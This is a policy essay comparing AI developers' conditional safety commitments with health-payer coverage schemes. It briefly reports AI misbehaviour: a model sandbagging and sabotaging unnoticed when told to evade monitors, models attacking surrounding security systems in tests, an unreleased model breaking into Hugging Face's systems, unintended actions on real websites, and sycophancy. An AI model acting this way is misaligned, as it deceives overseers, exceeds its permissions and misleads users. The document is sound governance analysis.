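| If competitors do not follow | No duty to delay | Safeguards may fall, under conditions | Adoption may depend on others (February 2025 text) |

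All three companies judge their own models. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate can decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects board members, must approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous. This requirement is useful because it involves other people when a company is most likely to excuse itself from its commitments.

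The frameworks are least detailed about models that people already use. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. The policy doesn't specify what happens to a model if the benefits don't justify the risks. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.

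OpenAI comes closest to a withdrawal trigger in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. But if something materially undermines those reasons for a model covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises only to reassess the risks and update its report on the model.

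### How the promises changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this commitment as covering deployment as well as development.

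In October 2024 Anthropic kept that commitment but loosened several of the conditions around it. Until then, a model that showed certain abilities to survive and copy itself without human help would automatically have required stricter safeguards. Anthropic decided that abilities at that level called for further testing instead of stricter safeguards. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, arguing that they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and instead required a reasoned case that a model was well below each threshold.

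The same version contained a withdrawal clause. If Anthropic could not give a model the required safeguards, or adequate temporary ones, it would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with one below the threshold. Few promises in either field were as complete, since this one specified the triggering event, the action and what users would have afterwards.

Anthropic revised its policy twice in 2025 shortly before it first had to act on it. On 31 March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. That commitment would probably have come due within two months, when Claude Opus 4 became the first model to receive the protections known as ASL-3. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities don't develop in distinct levels.

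On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security part of ASL-3 so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee able to steal the model. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through jailbreaks than through theft. The argument is reasonable on security grounds, but Anthropic was about to have to meet the standard, so outsiders can't tell how much the deadline influenced the argument.

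The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the general promise to pause. The new version has no de-deployment clause either. Anthropic said it was responding to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, it argued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The company wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

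By its own account, then, Anthropic removed the promise before it had to pause but after it began to think it might have to. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Those reasons have some merit, since a unilateral pause makes more sense for a company that expects governments or competitors to follow, which was easier to believe in 2023. But a promise to stop is valuable mostly because it holds when stopping would hurt the company, and competition is the main reason stopping would hurt.

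Critics objected mainly that people had relied on the promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance and that outsiders should hold it accountable. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI laboratories worthless.

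Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on whether its commitment was only the written policy or also what employees said about it. The company had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and it published the new version. If employees described the policy as binding, though, they promised more than was in the text. A footnote in the 2024 version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. The new version went much further, because it made the duty to delay depend on competitors from the start.

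Anthropic has since restored a little of what it removed. In April 2026 it clarified that it might pause even when the policy did not require it to, and it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of its risk reports. In May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, saying the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about.

The July revision concerned the threshold on which Anthropic's remaining duty to delay depends. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic made clear that the pace must actually double, so the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research dramatically faster but other obstacles slowed it by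 the same amount. Anthropic reasons that progress would probably continue at the same pace in that case, but this means a chip shortage, for example, could keep the threshold from being met while AI took over much of the research.

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, when it said it was on the cusp of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. Two months later it announced that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. No model came near the Critical threshold until about 16 months after the rewrite.

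The April 2025 version set out the competitor clause. OpenAI reasoned that another developer's careless release could raise overall risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. The company also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics. It no longer judged safeguards by re-running its capability tests on the protected model, a method it now called flawed.

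*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because of how it handled the level of assurance required. It also noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI acknowledged this, writing that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. The update was still unfinished in August 2026, when the first candidate for a Critical model appeared.

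Most of these revisions came before the company had to act, and several came only just before. The timing looks bad but doesn't prove bad faith, because a developer learns what is wrong with a threshold by getting close to it, which is also when keeping the threshold could hurt its business. Requiring an outside body to approve changes could help distinguish fixing a flawed threshold from avoiding its consequences. Anthropic's board approves changes in consultation with the company's trust, which provides some protection, though neither body is independent in the way a regulator is.

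### Anthropic's safeguards before release

Anthropic did what it had promised in May 2025 when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It released the model on schedule and accepted the burden of the extra protections. The episode shows that a published condition can change what a developer does, at least when the developer can meet the condition and still release the product.

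Anthropic's uncertainty about the model counted in favour of caution. The current policy's rules on competitors require Anthropic to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about what others are doing, so uncertainty about competitors would count against caution.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a new model more than it had promised to. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. It did not release the model to the public, although many customers would have paid for it.

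But no published threshold required the restriction. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattacks as such, and the company's record of changes since February doesn't mention removing a cyber threshold. Anthropic deserves credit for its improvised decision about this one model, but outsiders have little basis for predicting what it would do with the next, since it could have lifted the restriction at any time without breaking a commitment.

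Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. That claim is less demanding under Anthropic's 2026 policy than it would have been under its 2023 policy, because the 2026 policy creates a firm duty to delay only in the two competitive situations. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November was also voluntary.

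### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's model Astra provided the hardest test so far of a published condition. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of any model that reached the Critical level in cybersecurity until the company had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when told only the general goal.

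The company took 27 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to releasing it:

- **July 2026:** After another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.
- **7 August:** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet new security controls.
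- **18 August:** Some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, but many other tasks remained on hold, as did OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind.
- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted the large training run.
- **1 September:** OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and, on the same day, that its safeguards were sufficient for release.
- **3 September:** OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first.

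The July pause was improvised, since the framework had no rule for responding to an incident and Astra had not been involved in this one. The measures OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) did follow from the framework. OpenAI tightened controls on Astra's network access and encrypted its weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (a system that acts through software tools). The monitors read the model's written reasoning and could alert staff to interrupt Astra.

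OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delays to the company's research from these steps, and estimates that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this could be the first time a leading AI company has committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns. OpenAI also told the White House about the delay, and an official there said it did so voluntarily.

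It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise. It had promised to halt development but halted only part of it. Work that met the new controls continued through August, while the company could not rule out that the model was Critical. OpenAI did not keep its promise if "halt further development" is read literally and strong suspicion should be enough to trigger the halt.

OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt applied only once it had established that the model was Critical, and that by then its safeguards were ready. This reading fits the text but would leave the clause with almost no force, because the company decides when to make the formal finding and could keep any model in the "cannot rule out" category until it had finished the safeguards. OpenAI restricted work on Astra weeks before the finding, which was more than this reading required. It seems to have respected the clause's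 purpose, which was to have safeguards in place before work continued, without carrying out the full halt that the clause describes.

It is also unclear what counts as having specified adequate safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI must choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it has to reach. The announcement of 1 September reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that, in tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of cases and Astra in none.

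Astra was much safer than its predecessor in these tests, and the refusal figure excludes other protections such as automatic filters. But OpenAI didn't state in the announcement what result would have been too low, so readers can't tell whether Astra was as safe as the company had decided in advance a Critical model should be.

Some of the evidence weighed against releasing Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these were artificial tests and that Astra broke security rules less often overall. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the model's safety documentation that a lack of observed failures did not establish that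 the model was reliable across settings. Much of the decision was therefore left to the company's judgement, though none of this shows that the release was a mistake.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising its safety framework now that models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the April 2025 thresholds to Astra, so it had not changed them to let the model pass.

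According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. If the report was right, OpenAI reorganised the people who judge whether the condition has been met just before it came due.

OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same Critical rating and released it in November. The day after the model's safety documentation appeared, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains models during research, tests and monitors them in internal use, and protects them against misuse after release. By then the halt clause had little remaining effect, because it applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Once the company considers that done for cyberattacks, it only has to decide whether the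 safeguards are good enough for later models with similar abilities. It can still decide they are not, and its decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it sometimes does. But in practice, the promise to stop developing Critical cyber models committed OpenAI to only one brief halt.

### Reversals and withdrawals

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and the company began restoring the previous version three days later. It later explained that its test results had looked good and that users in trials had liked the update, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. It had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the release.

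OpenAI rolled the update back quickly, including for people who were already using it. The company improvised this response. Its framework, revised ten days before the update, applies only to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model that tells people their bad ideas are brilliant falls far below that threshold. The decision was easy because OpenAI still had the earlier version and could switch users back to it, so nobody had to go without a model.

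OpenAI found a full removal much harder. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, some because they had become attached to the older model's manner, and within about a day the company said that paying subscribers could have it back. The removal was a product decision that OpenAI reversed because customers complained, and no safety condition was involved in either step. A developer that withdrew a popular model on safety grounds could expect at least as much pressure, and it would also have to explain a danger that most users had never noticed.

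The later retirement went better for OpenAI, which gave notice this time. It announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. By then, according to the company, only 0.1 per cent of users chose the model on a given day. OpenAI presented the removal as the ordinary replacement of an old product, not as the result of a commitment.

In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, although its own staff depended on that access. The company had found that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, as it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It considered the impact minimal. The July 2026 policy contains no condition that would have required the suspension, so this response was improvised too.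 It restricted testing, and customers kept their access to the models.

No developer in these episodes withdrew a frontier model from the public because of a published condition. The conditions that companies wrote in advance led them to add safeguards, delay models and narrow access before release. When companies changed or removed something already in use, they were responding to complaints, incidents or falling demand. Anthropic dropped the one clause that plainly required withdrawal, its promise to de-deploy a model it could not protect, in the rewrite of February 2026.

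## Writing the condition, the deadline and the default

Anyone drafting a conditional commitment has to decide four things before the system is in use. The condition can be a measurable threshold or a matter of judgement. It can depend on somebody finding harm or on the developer failing to show safety. The review can fall on a fixed date or wait until the evidence is ready. If the evidence is then inconclusive, access can continue or lapse by default. Health payers have tried all of these options, mostly the looser ones, and their experience suggests that the default deserves more attention than it usually gets.

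### A threshold or a judgement

Federici and colleagues found schemes for medical devices in seven European countries. The Dutch covenants fixed the required effectiveness in advance, but officials in the other six countries generally used the new data in their ordinary assessments without first deciding what result would end coverage.

Some of Medicare's early programmes were even vaguer. Zeitler and colleagues found in *Coverage With Evidence Development* that four of the 27 programmes named no specific question for the research to answer. All four dated from 2005 and 2006, the scheme's first two years. It is hard to see what result could have counted as a failure for them.

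Even after setting specific questions, CMS could end a programme without a finding either way, as it did with artificial hearts. Zeitler and colleagues found no feature of the programmes that distinguished the treatments CMS approved from those whose national decisions it revoked. They recommend agreeing success criteria for each treatment at the outset, which would give CMS firmer grounds for reconsidering any treatment that fails to meet them.

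The case for judgement is that products differ. In its *National Coverage Analysis Evidence Review Proposed Guidance Document, Summary of Comments Received*, CMS declined a commenter's request to define "sufficient" evidence, explaining that the strongest study designs may not be feasible for some technologies and that long follow-up matters more for some conditions than for others. These differences are a good reason not to use one threshold for every product, but an agency can still set a threshold for each product, as the Dutch did. CMS itself now asks researchers for something similar.

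For an AI system, a usable threshold would specify the test as well as the number. A promise that a model will "reliably refuse" to help with cyberattacks leaves the standard to whoever interprets "reliably". If the promise is instead that fewer than 1 in 100 disguised requests for such help will succeed, on a set of requests the developer has not seen, the model can clearly fail it. OpenAI's announcement about Astra included a refusal rate but no pass mark.

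Judgement is still useful, because testers may find something alarming that the threshold doesn't cover. A drafter can make room for judgement by letting the judge be stricter than the threshold requires, but never more lenient.

### Finding harm or failing to show safety

If testers send a model 100 disguised requests and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, all 100 requests would fail about one time in 20.

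Suppose one developer has promised to withdraw its model if testing shows that more than 1 in 100 requests succeed, and another has promised to withdraw its model unless testing shows that fewer than 1 in 100 do. The promises are worded almost identically, and both developers get the result above. The developer that promised to act on harm keeps its model on sale, while the one that promised to show safety has to withdraw its model or run about 200 more attempts without a single success.

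Withdrawing a system only after a finding of harm protects useful systems from removal on suspicion alone. This rule suits harms that are small and easy to notice, but a developer can avoid a finding by testing less. If the developer instead has to show that the system is safe, inadequate testing counts against the developer.

Requiring proof of safety makes more sense for severe harms, because nobody wants to discover them by experience. But testing cannot show that a risk is zero, so the commitment has to state how low the risk must be and how confident the testers must be. Without those two figures, a judge could pass or fail any system depending on whether they were friendly or hostile to it.

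Anthropic and OpenAI tightened protections on Claude Opus 4 and Astra, respectively, because they had not shown that the models were safe, but neither company had promised to withdraw a released model if the doubt persisted.

### A fixed date or an open period

Medicare's conditional programmes had no set timetable for reconsideration. The four that ended in approval took between 4 and 12 years. Zeitler and colleagues argue that this discourages research, because a company may not want to pay for a study when it doesn't know how long the programme will last or what would count as success. A stalled programme also harms patients, who are either missing a treatment that works or receiving one that doesn't.

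CMS revised its guidance in August 2024, for the first time in ten years. In the new version of *Coverage with Evidence Development*, it expects a study's sponsor to agree to a written schedule for starting the study, enrolling patients and reporting interim and final results. The sponsor also sets a threshold for the main health outcome, in consultation with CMS and the federal health research agency. Final results are due within 12 months of the study's primary completion date. CMS says conditional coverage "should be time-limited" and plans to re-examine the evidence at a date tied to a study's completion.

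These changes should improve the studies, but they barely change the default. The guidance does not bind CMS. The threshold applies to the study, and no rule ends coverage if a study misses it.

In comments on the draft, an academic medical centre suggested that CMS consider ending CED when sponsors fail to meet their reporting conditions. CMS replied that a decision stays in place until the agency reconsiders it, and that manufacturers who want continued coverage have an interest in reporting. Another commenter proposed a three-year limit, with an extension of up to two years. CMS refused because it thought most studies of products already on the market would need longer, particularly those measuring how long a benefit lasts. Researchers who rely on routine data may have to wait 18 months to get it. CMS also declined to add the word "timely" to one of its principles.

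In another programme that month, the agency completed the rules for a new route to coverage for breakthrough devices (CMS, 2024). It had originally proposed a period of three to five years, but Foley & Lardner's *Medicare Coverage* explains that the final version ties coverage to the manufacturer's evidence plan instead.

The new route at least specifies the possible outcomes. According to Sidley's *Healthcare Update* (2024), CMS can grant coverage without further study, continue the conditions, refuse coverage nationally or leave the decision to regional contractors. CMS therefore announces from the start that it may refuse coverage, but it has no deadline for deciding.

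No single period suits every study, as CMS says, but a drafter can work out a date from the study itself. Federici and colleagues report that England accepted devices into its scheme only if researchers could gather useful data within the likely timescale of one to two years. In Switzerland, sponsors had to report every year, and slow recruitment or poor data could end a scheme early.

Deadlines slip even when payers set them. McPhail and Bubela say data collection in England's Cancer Drugs Fund is meant to take up to two years, yet drugs have often stayed in the fund much longer. If the deadline only triggers a review, officials can postpone the review without consequences for the manufacturer. They are less able to delay if access ends on that date unless they renew it.

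### Germany's deadline for health apps

Germany has written a deadline of this stronger kind into law. Since 2020, its statutory health insurers have paid for health apps listed in an official directory, including apps for depression, obesity and tinnitus. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) can provisionally list an app in a lower risk class before its maker has proved that it benefits patients. The maker then has 12 months to supply the proof, or 24 at most, after which BfArM is supposed to remove the app.

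GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of these insurers, has published the results to the end of 2025. The table compares them with the association's earlier count, which reflects the position at the end of 2024.

| Provisional listings | Earlier count | 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total so far | 56 | 60 |
| Made permanent | 26 | 34 |
| Still on trial | 21 | 10 |
| Removed | 9 | 16 |

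Of the 50 finished trials, 16 (32 per cent) ended in removal, compared with 12 per cent for the Cancer Drugs Fund. Removals are also becoming more common. BfArM removed seven apps in 2025, the most in any year, while eight moved to permanent listing. About one in five of the 34 permanent listings restricted what the app had originally covered.

The deadline probably explains part of the difference from England, because a maker without proof loses its listing even if nobody has shown that the app is useless. But Germany lists apps on little evidence, so more of them may have been poor when they were listed. Removing an app is also likely to meet less resistance than removing a cancer drug.

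Trials have not always ended by the deadline. A document published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, describes one-year trials stretching to two years "in many cases". All but one of the seven apps removed in 2025 had been on trial for more than 12 months. Some trials exceeded the legal maximum, including that of the most expensive app so far, at €2,077.40, which reached 29 months.

The longest trial, that of the migraine prevention app sinCephalea, lasted over three years. BfArM removed the app from the directory after 24 months because it saw no proof of benefit. A court then ordered the app back in emergency proceedings, and insurers went on paying the maker's chosen price of €690. The maker entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025, so insurers will probably not recover the more than €10 million they may be owed. The app left the directory again in January 2026, after another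 court decision.

Under the law, access to sinCephalea lapsed by default, but during the lawsuit it continued by default. A drafter can reduce the risk of such a reversal by specifying what happens to access during an appeal, although a court may still overrule the arrangement.

A lapse also doesn't by itself return money already paid. When an app fails, its maker keeps what it received in the first year and must repay only what it received after that. Insurers spent nearly €8 million on the first year of apps that BfArM later removed. An AI developer whose deployment lapses after a year would likewise keep that year's revenue, unless the commitment dealt with it separately.

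GKV-Spitzenverband wants to abolish provisional listing. Its members pay for the apps, so it has a reason to stress the failures. BVMed, the German medical technology industry's association, has the opposite interest. It calls the insurers' conclusion one-sided and suggests that some requirements for proof may be opaque or very high. If it is right, some of the 16 removed apps worked but their makers could not prove it.

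### When the evidence is inconclusive

The number of good products worth losing in this way depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In a constructed example, 100 AI deployments are each studied, and 20 are unsafe and 80 are safe. Sixty per cent of the studies give the right answer, and somebody acts on it. The other 40 per cent are inconclusive, equally often for safe and unsafe systems, which leaves 8 unsafe and 32 safe systems without an answer.

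If access continues by default, the 8 unsafe systems stay in use. If access lapses, the 32 safe ones go.

Let *H* be the loss from leaving an unsafe system in use and *L* the loss from withdrawing a safe one. Continuing leads to a loss of 8*H* and lapsing to a loss of 32*L*, so lapsing is better when *H* is more than four times *L*.

The share of studies that are inconclusive makes no difference to this ratio. If only 10 per cent were inconclusive, 2 unsafe systems and 8 safe ones would be left, and the break-even point would still be four. What matters is *p*, the proportion of unsafe systems among the inconclusive cases. Lapsing is better when *H*/*L* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*:

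| Unsafe share of inconclusive cases | Lapsing is better if *H* is more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × *L* |
| 20% | 4 × *L* |
| 5% | 19 × *L* |
| 1% | 99 × *L* |

A model that could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack might well do more than 99 times as much damage as losing a safe model would, so access to it should lapse even if the developer thinks the danger unlikely. If wrongly continuing access and wrongly ending it would do about the same harm, as they might for a harmless but possibly useless app, access should continue unless more than half of the doubtful cases are bad. On this reasoning alone, Germany's rule looks rather harsh on low-risk apps.

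But the default also affects how hard people try to get an answer. A developer that keeps its access when a study is inconclusive has little reason to pay for a better one. Federici and colleagues report that in France, where payment for a device continues while its manufacturer collects data, the requested evidence was often missing at reassessment. Suppose that a lapsing default led developers to run better studies, so that 10 per cent were inconclusive instead of 40 per cent. Lapsing would then remove 8 safe systems, while the continuing default, with its weaker studies, would leave 8 unsafe ones in use. The break-even point would be one instead of four.

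Nobody has measured an effect of that size, and it did not occur with home oxygen for cluster headaches. Medicare made coverage of that treatment conditional on research, but nobody studied it. The threat of losing access motivates only those who have something to lose and can afford the research.

A drafter can also reduce *L* by letting access lapse only for new users, as the Dutch programme first did with ataluren. Existing users then keep a system that may be unsafe, so this works better for products that waste money than for products that endanger other people.

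### Loosening and tightening in Utah

Some schemes ease their safeguards in stages as experience builds up. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

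Utah had already let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. In that pilot, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Nolla's system makes new prescribing decisions, though for a much narrower range of treatments, and moves through its stages faster.

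In both pilots, oversight loosens after a set number of patients, but a system can reach its 101st patient without having prescribed well. A run of 100 prescriptions without a serious error is compatible with an error rate of up to 3 per cent, and a run of 500 with a rate of up to 0.6 per cent. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing among the first 500. Rare errors may therefore first appear when physicians are checking least, so the scheme also needs a rule for returning to closer review.

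The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months from the day the system becomes available. The permission then ends unless the parties extend it, which is a sound default for the pilot as a whole.

During the 12 months, the company must follow the safety protocol in its proposal. Any amendment to the proposal needs the signatures of all parties, including the company, so a rule for tightening review should be in the protocol from the start. Otherwise, the state has to ask the company to accept one after something has gone wrong, when the company has the most reason to refuse.

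Such a rule can be short. For example, physicians might check 50 prescriptions a week and return to approving every prescription if they find three or more errors. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the rule would trigger by chance about once every 70 weeks. If the rate rose to 10 per cent, the rule would have an 89 per cent chance of triggering in the first week. OpenAI could set a similar rule each time it widens access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities.

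The wording of a default needs as much care as the numbers. If a change in the law affects the Utah agreement, the existing terms stay in force until the parties sign an amendment. If they can't agree on one, the agreement ends on the day the law took effect or the day the parties agree that no amendment is possible, whichever is later. Read literally, this lets a party keep the agreement going by refusing to agree that no amendment is possible, at least until the 12 months run out.

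### Rules that age and rules that people game

Officials told Federici and colleagues that a decision rule fixed at the start could become outdated if the device or its market changed unexpectedly, and that stopping rules could be hard to apply once a scheme was under way. AI changes faster than medical devices, and some of the revisions developers made to their thresholds were probably real corrections.

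This objection is strong against rules with no end date, but much weaker if the rule and the permission to deploy expire together. If both last six months, the rule is never more than six months old, and the developer has to agree a new one to continue deploying the model. Between renewals, the commitment can let the developer tighten a rule at any time but forbid it to relax one once testing has begun. This lets the developer correct a bad threshold but prevents it from loosening one in response to a result it dislikes.

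Gaming is harder to deal with. A developer that knows the threshold can train its model to pass the test without making it safer. It can also release a slightly different version and claim that the deadline applied only to the old one. Leaving the decision to judgement doesn't remove the problem, because the developer can try to persuade the judge instead.

Publishing the pass mark but keeping the test questions secret makes it harder to train a model to the test. Payers have partly solved the new-version problem. Most of the European device schemes covered a class of devices or a procedure, so a new model from the same manufacturer did not necessarily fall outside the scheme. An AI commitment could similarly apply a model's deadline to each later version, unless the developer shows that the new version differs from its predecessor in ways that matter to the risk. Without such a clause, a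 commitment could expire before anyone could apply it, because developers replace models so quickly.

A clause built on these choices might read as follows:

> Public access to this model, and to any later version with similar abilities, ends on 30 June unless outside testers report by 31 May, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 100 unseen requests for help with a cyberattack succeed. An inconclusive report does not extend access. The company may not relax this condition after testing begins.

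This clause would sometimes remove a model that was safe enough. If the testers used 300 requests, the model could pass only if none succeeded, and a model with a true success rate of 1 in 500 would fail 45 per cent of the time. With 1,000 requests, the testers could allow up to four successes, and the same model would fail about 5 per cent of the time. A developer that objects to withdrawing safe models under a strict default can therefore avoid most of those withdrawals by paying for a larger test.

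## Getting evidence that could count against the system

A developer can pay for a very large test and still learn nothing that would oblige it to act. A withdrawal condition has no effect if no one is going to run a study that could meet it.

Suppose a payer promises to stop covering a new operation if it causes more complications than the old one. The new operation actually causes complications in 15 per cent of patients, compared with 10 per cent for the old one. A study that follows 100 patients after each operation has less than a 20 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 700 patients in each group, the chance is about 80 per cent. A payer that relies on the smaller study will probably never have to stop covering the operation, even though the promise is worded the same way in both cases.

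Before a study starts, health economists can use a value-of-information analysis to estimate how likely the study is to change a decision and how much better the new decision would be. If no plausible result would change the decision, the study is worth nothing to the payer, even if the science is excellent. Dutch guidelines recommended such an analysis for the hospital drugs that the country covered conditionally from 2006 to 2012. Makady and colleagues found no such analysis in the research proposals for the 12 drugs that completed the scheme.

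### Incentives after coverage begins

A manufacturer needs good evidence to get its drug covered, but it has less reason to produce that evidence once coverage has begun, because the results could end the coverage. In the Dutch scheme, manufacturers paid for the follow-up studies and medical specialists carried them out. If a study turned out badly, the manufacturer could lose revenue and the specialists' patients could lose a treatment.

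*Conditional Financing of Drugs in the Netherlands* (Makady, van Acker and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 30 stakeholders in the scheme, including people from the health ministry, insurers, drug companies and patients' organisations. Forty-three per cent said the scheme's designers had ignored these conflicts of interest. The questions were open, so the others did not necessarily disagree. Half said the scheme had partly achieved its aims, and the other half said it had not achieved them.

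A company can have a strong financial incentive to let a study fail to produce data. Suppose continued coverage is worth €100 million to a company, a sound study costs €5 million, and the company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the study will end coverage. Running the study properly costs the company €35 million on average, ignoring any extra sales from a good result. The company avoids that loss if the study fails and coverage continues without the data. To remove the incentive, missing data would have to end coverage more than 35 per cent of the time, or bring a fine of more than €35 million. The penalty would have to be larger for a company with more doubts about its product.

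The Dutch scheme had no sanctions, so a company risked little by running a weak study, possibly far less than by running a strong one. Nobody has shown that a company deliberately ran a bad study, and the ordinary difficulties of research explain much of what went wrong.

### What went wrong in the Dutch studies

The Dutch institute's scientific committee judged the cost-effectiveness evidence inadequate for five of the 12 drugs. For three drugs, it could not tell whether doctors were treating the right patients. The committee had criticised the research plans before the studies began, but researchers followed its advice in full for only five drugs and in part for six.

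The twelfth drug, trastuzumab, had no research plan to criticise. It was also the only one of the 12 that did not overrun the planned four years. Natalizumab took more than seven and a half years.

Forty per cent of the interviewees said researchers had no clear or agreed guidance on how to design the studies. The institute finished its guidance in 2008, two years after the scheme began. Researchers often collected long lists of data that later proved to have little relevance to the question. A third of interviewees called the studies generally poor. Some studies had no control group. Others used patients who had declined the drug as controls, and these patients may have differed from the treated patients in ways that affected their health.

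Because patients could get the drug without joining a study, many studies were too small and their patients were not typical. Cancer treatment also changed faster than the research. A drug under study for patients whose first treatment had failed could become the standard first treatment before the study ended.

Interim reviews might have caught some of these problems, and 27 per cent of interviewees complained that the scheme had no way of monitoring progress. Guidance from December 2008 recommended reports after one and three years, although some interviewees recalled that no guideline set a review date. By then, 10 of the 12 drugs had already entered the scheme, and interviewees said the institute had no authority to insist on reports. Of the 249 criticisms the committee recorded, 181 came at reassessment, when it was too late to collect the data differently. Some of this imbalance is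 natural, because a finished study offers more to criticise than a plan.

### Unanswered questions in the Cancer Drugs Fund

England's Cancer Drugs Fund is for drugs whose uncertainties more data could settle. NICE staff assess whether each cancer drug is suitable for the fund (Paul, Wakefield and colleagues, 2025, *Trends In Uncertainties And Outcomes Following An Assessment Of Cancer Topic Suitability*). This screening should exclude questions that the data cannot answer, but many seem to get through.

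Okediji and colleagues found that 14 of 30 uncertainties (47 per cent) were unresolved at reassessment. The data had fully resolved 11 and partly resolved five. This count gives trivial and serious uncertainties the same weight. The team expected full results by autumn 2026, but its abstract for a conference that November contains only the preliminary figures.

The questions probably remain unanswered partly because the Fund often lacks data on the older treatments. *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types* found that NICE's committees often worried that trials were too short to show how long patients lived and that there were problems with the comparison treatment. Following patients for longer helps with the first problem, but not with the second if researchers look only at patients taking the new drug.

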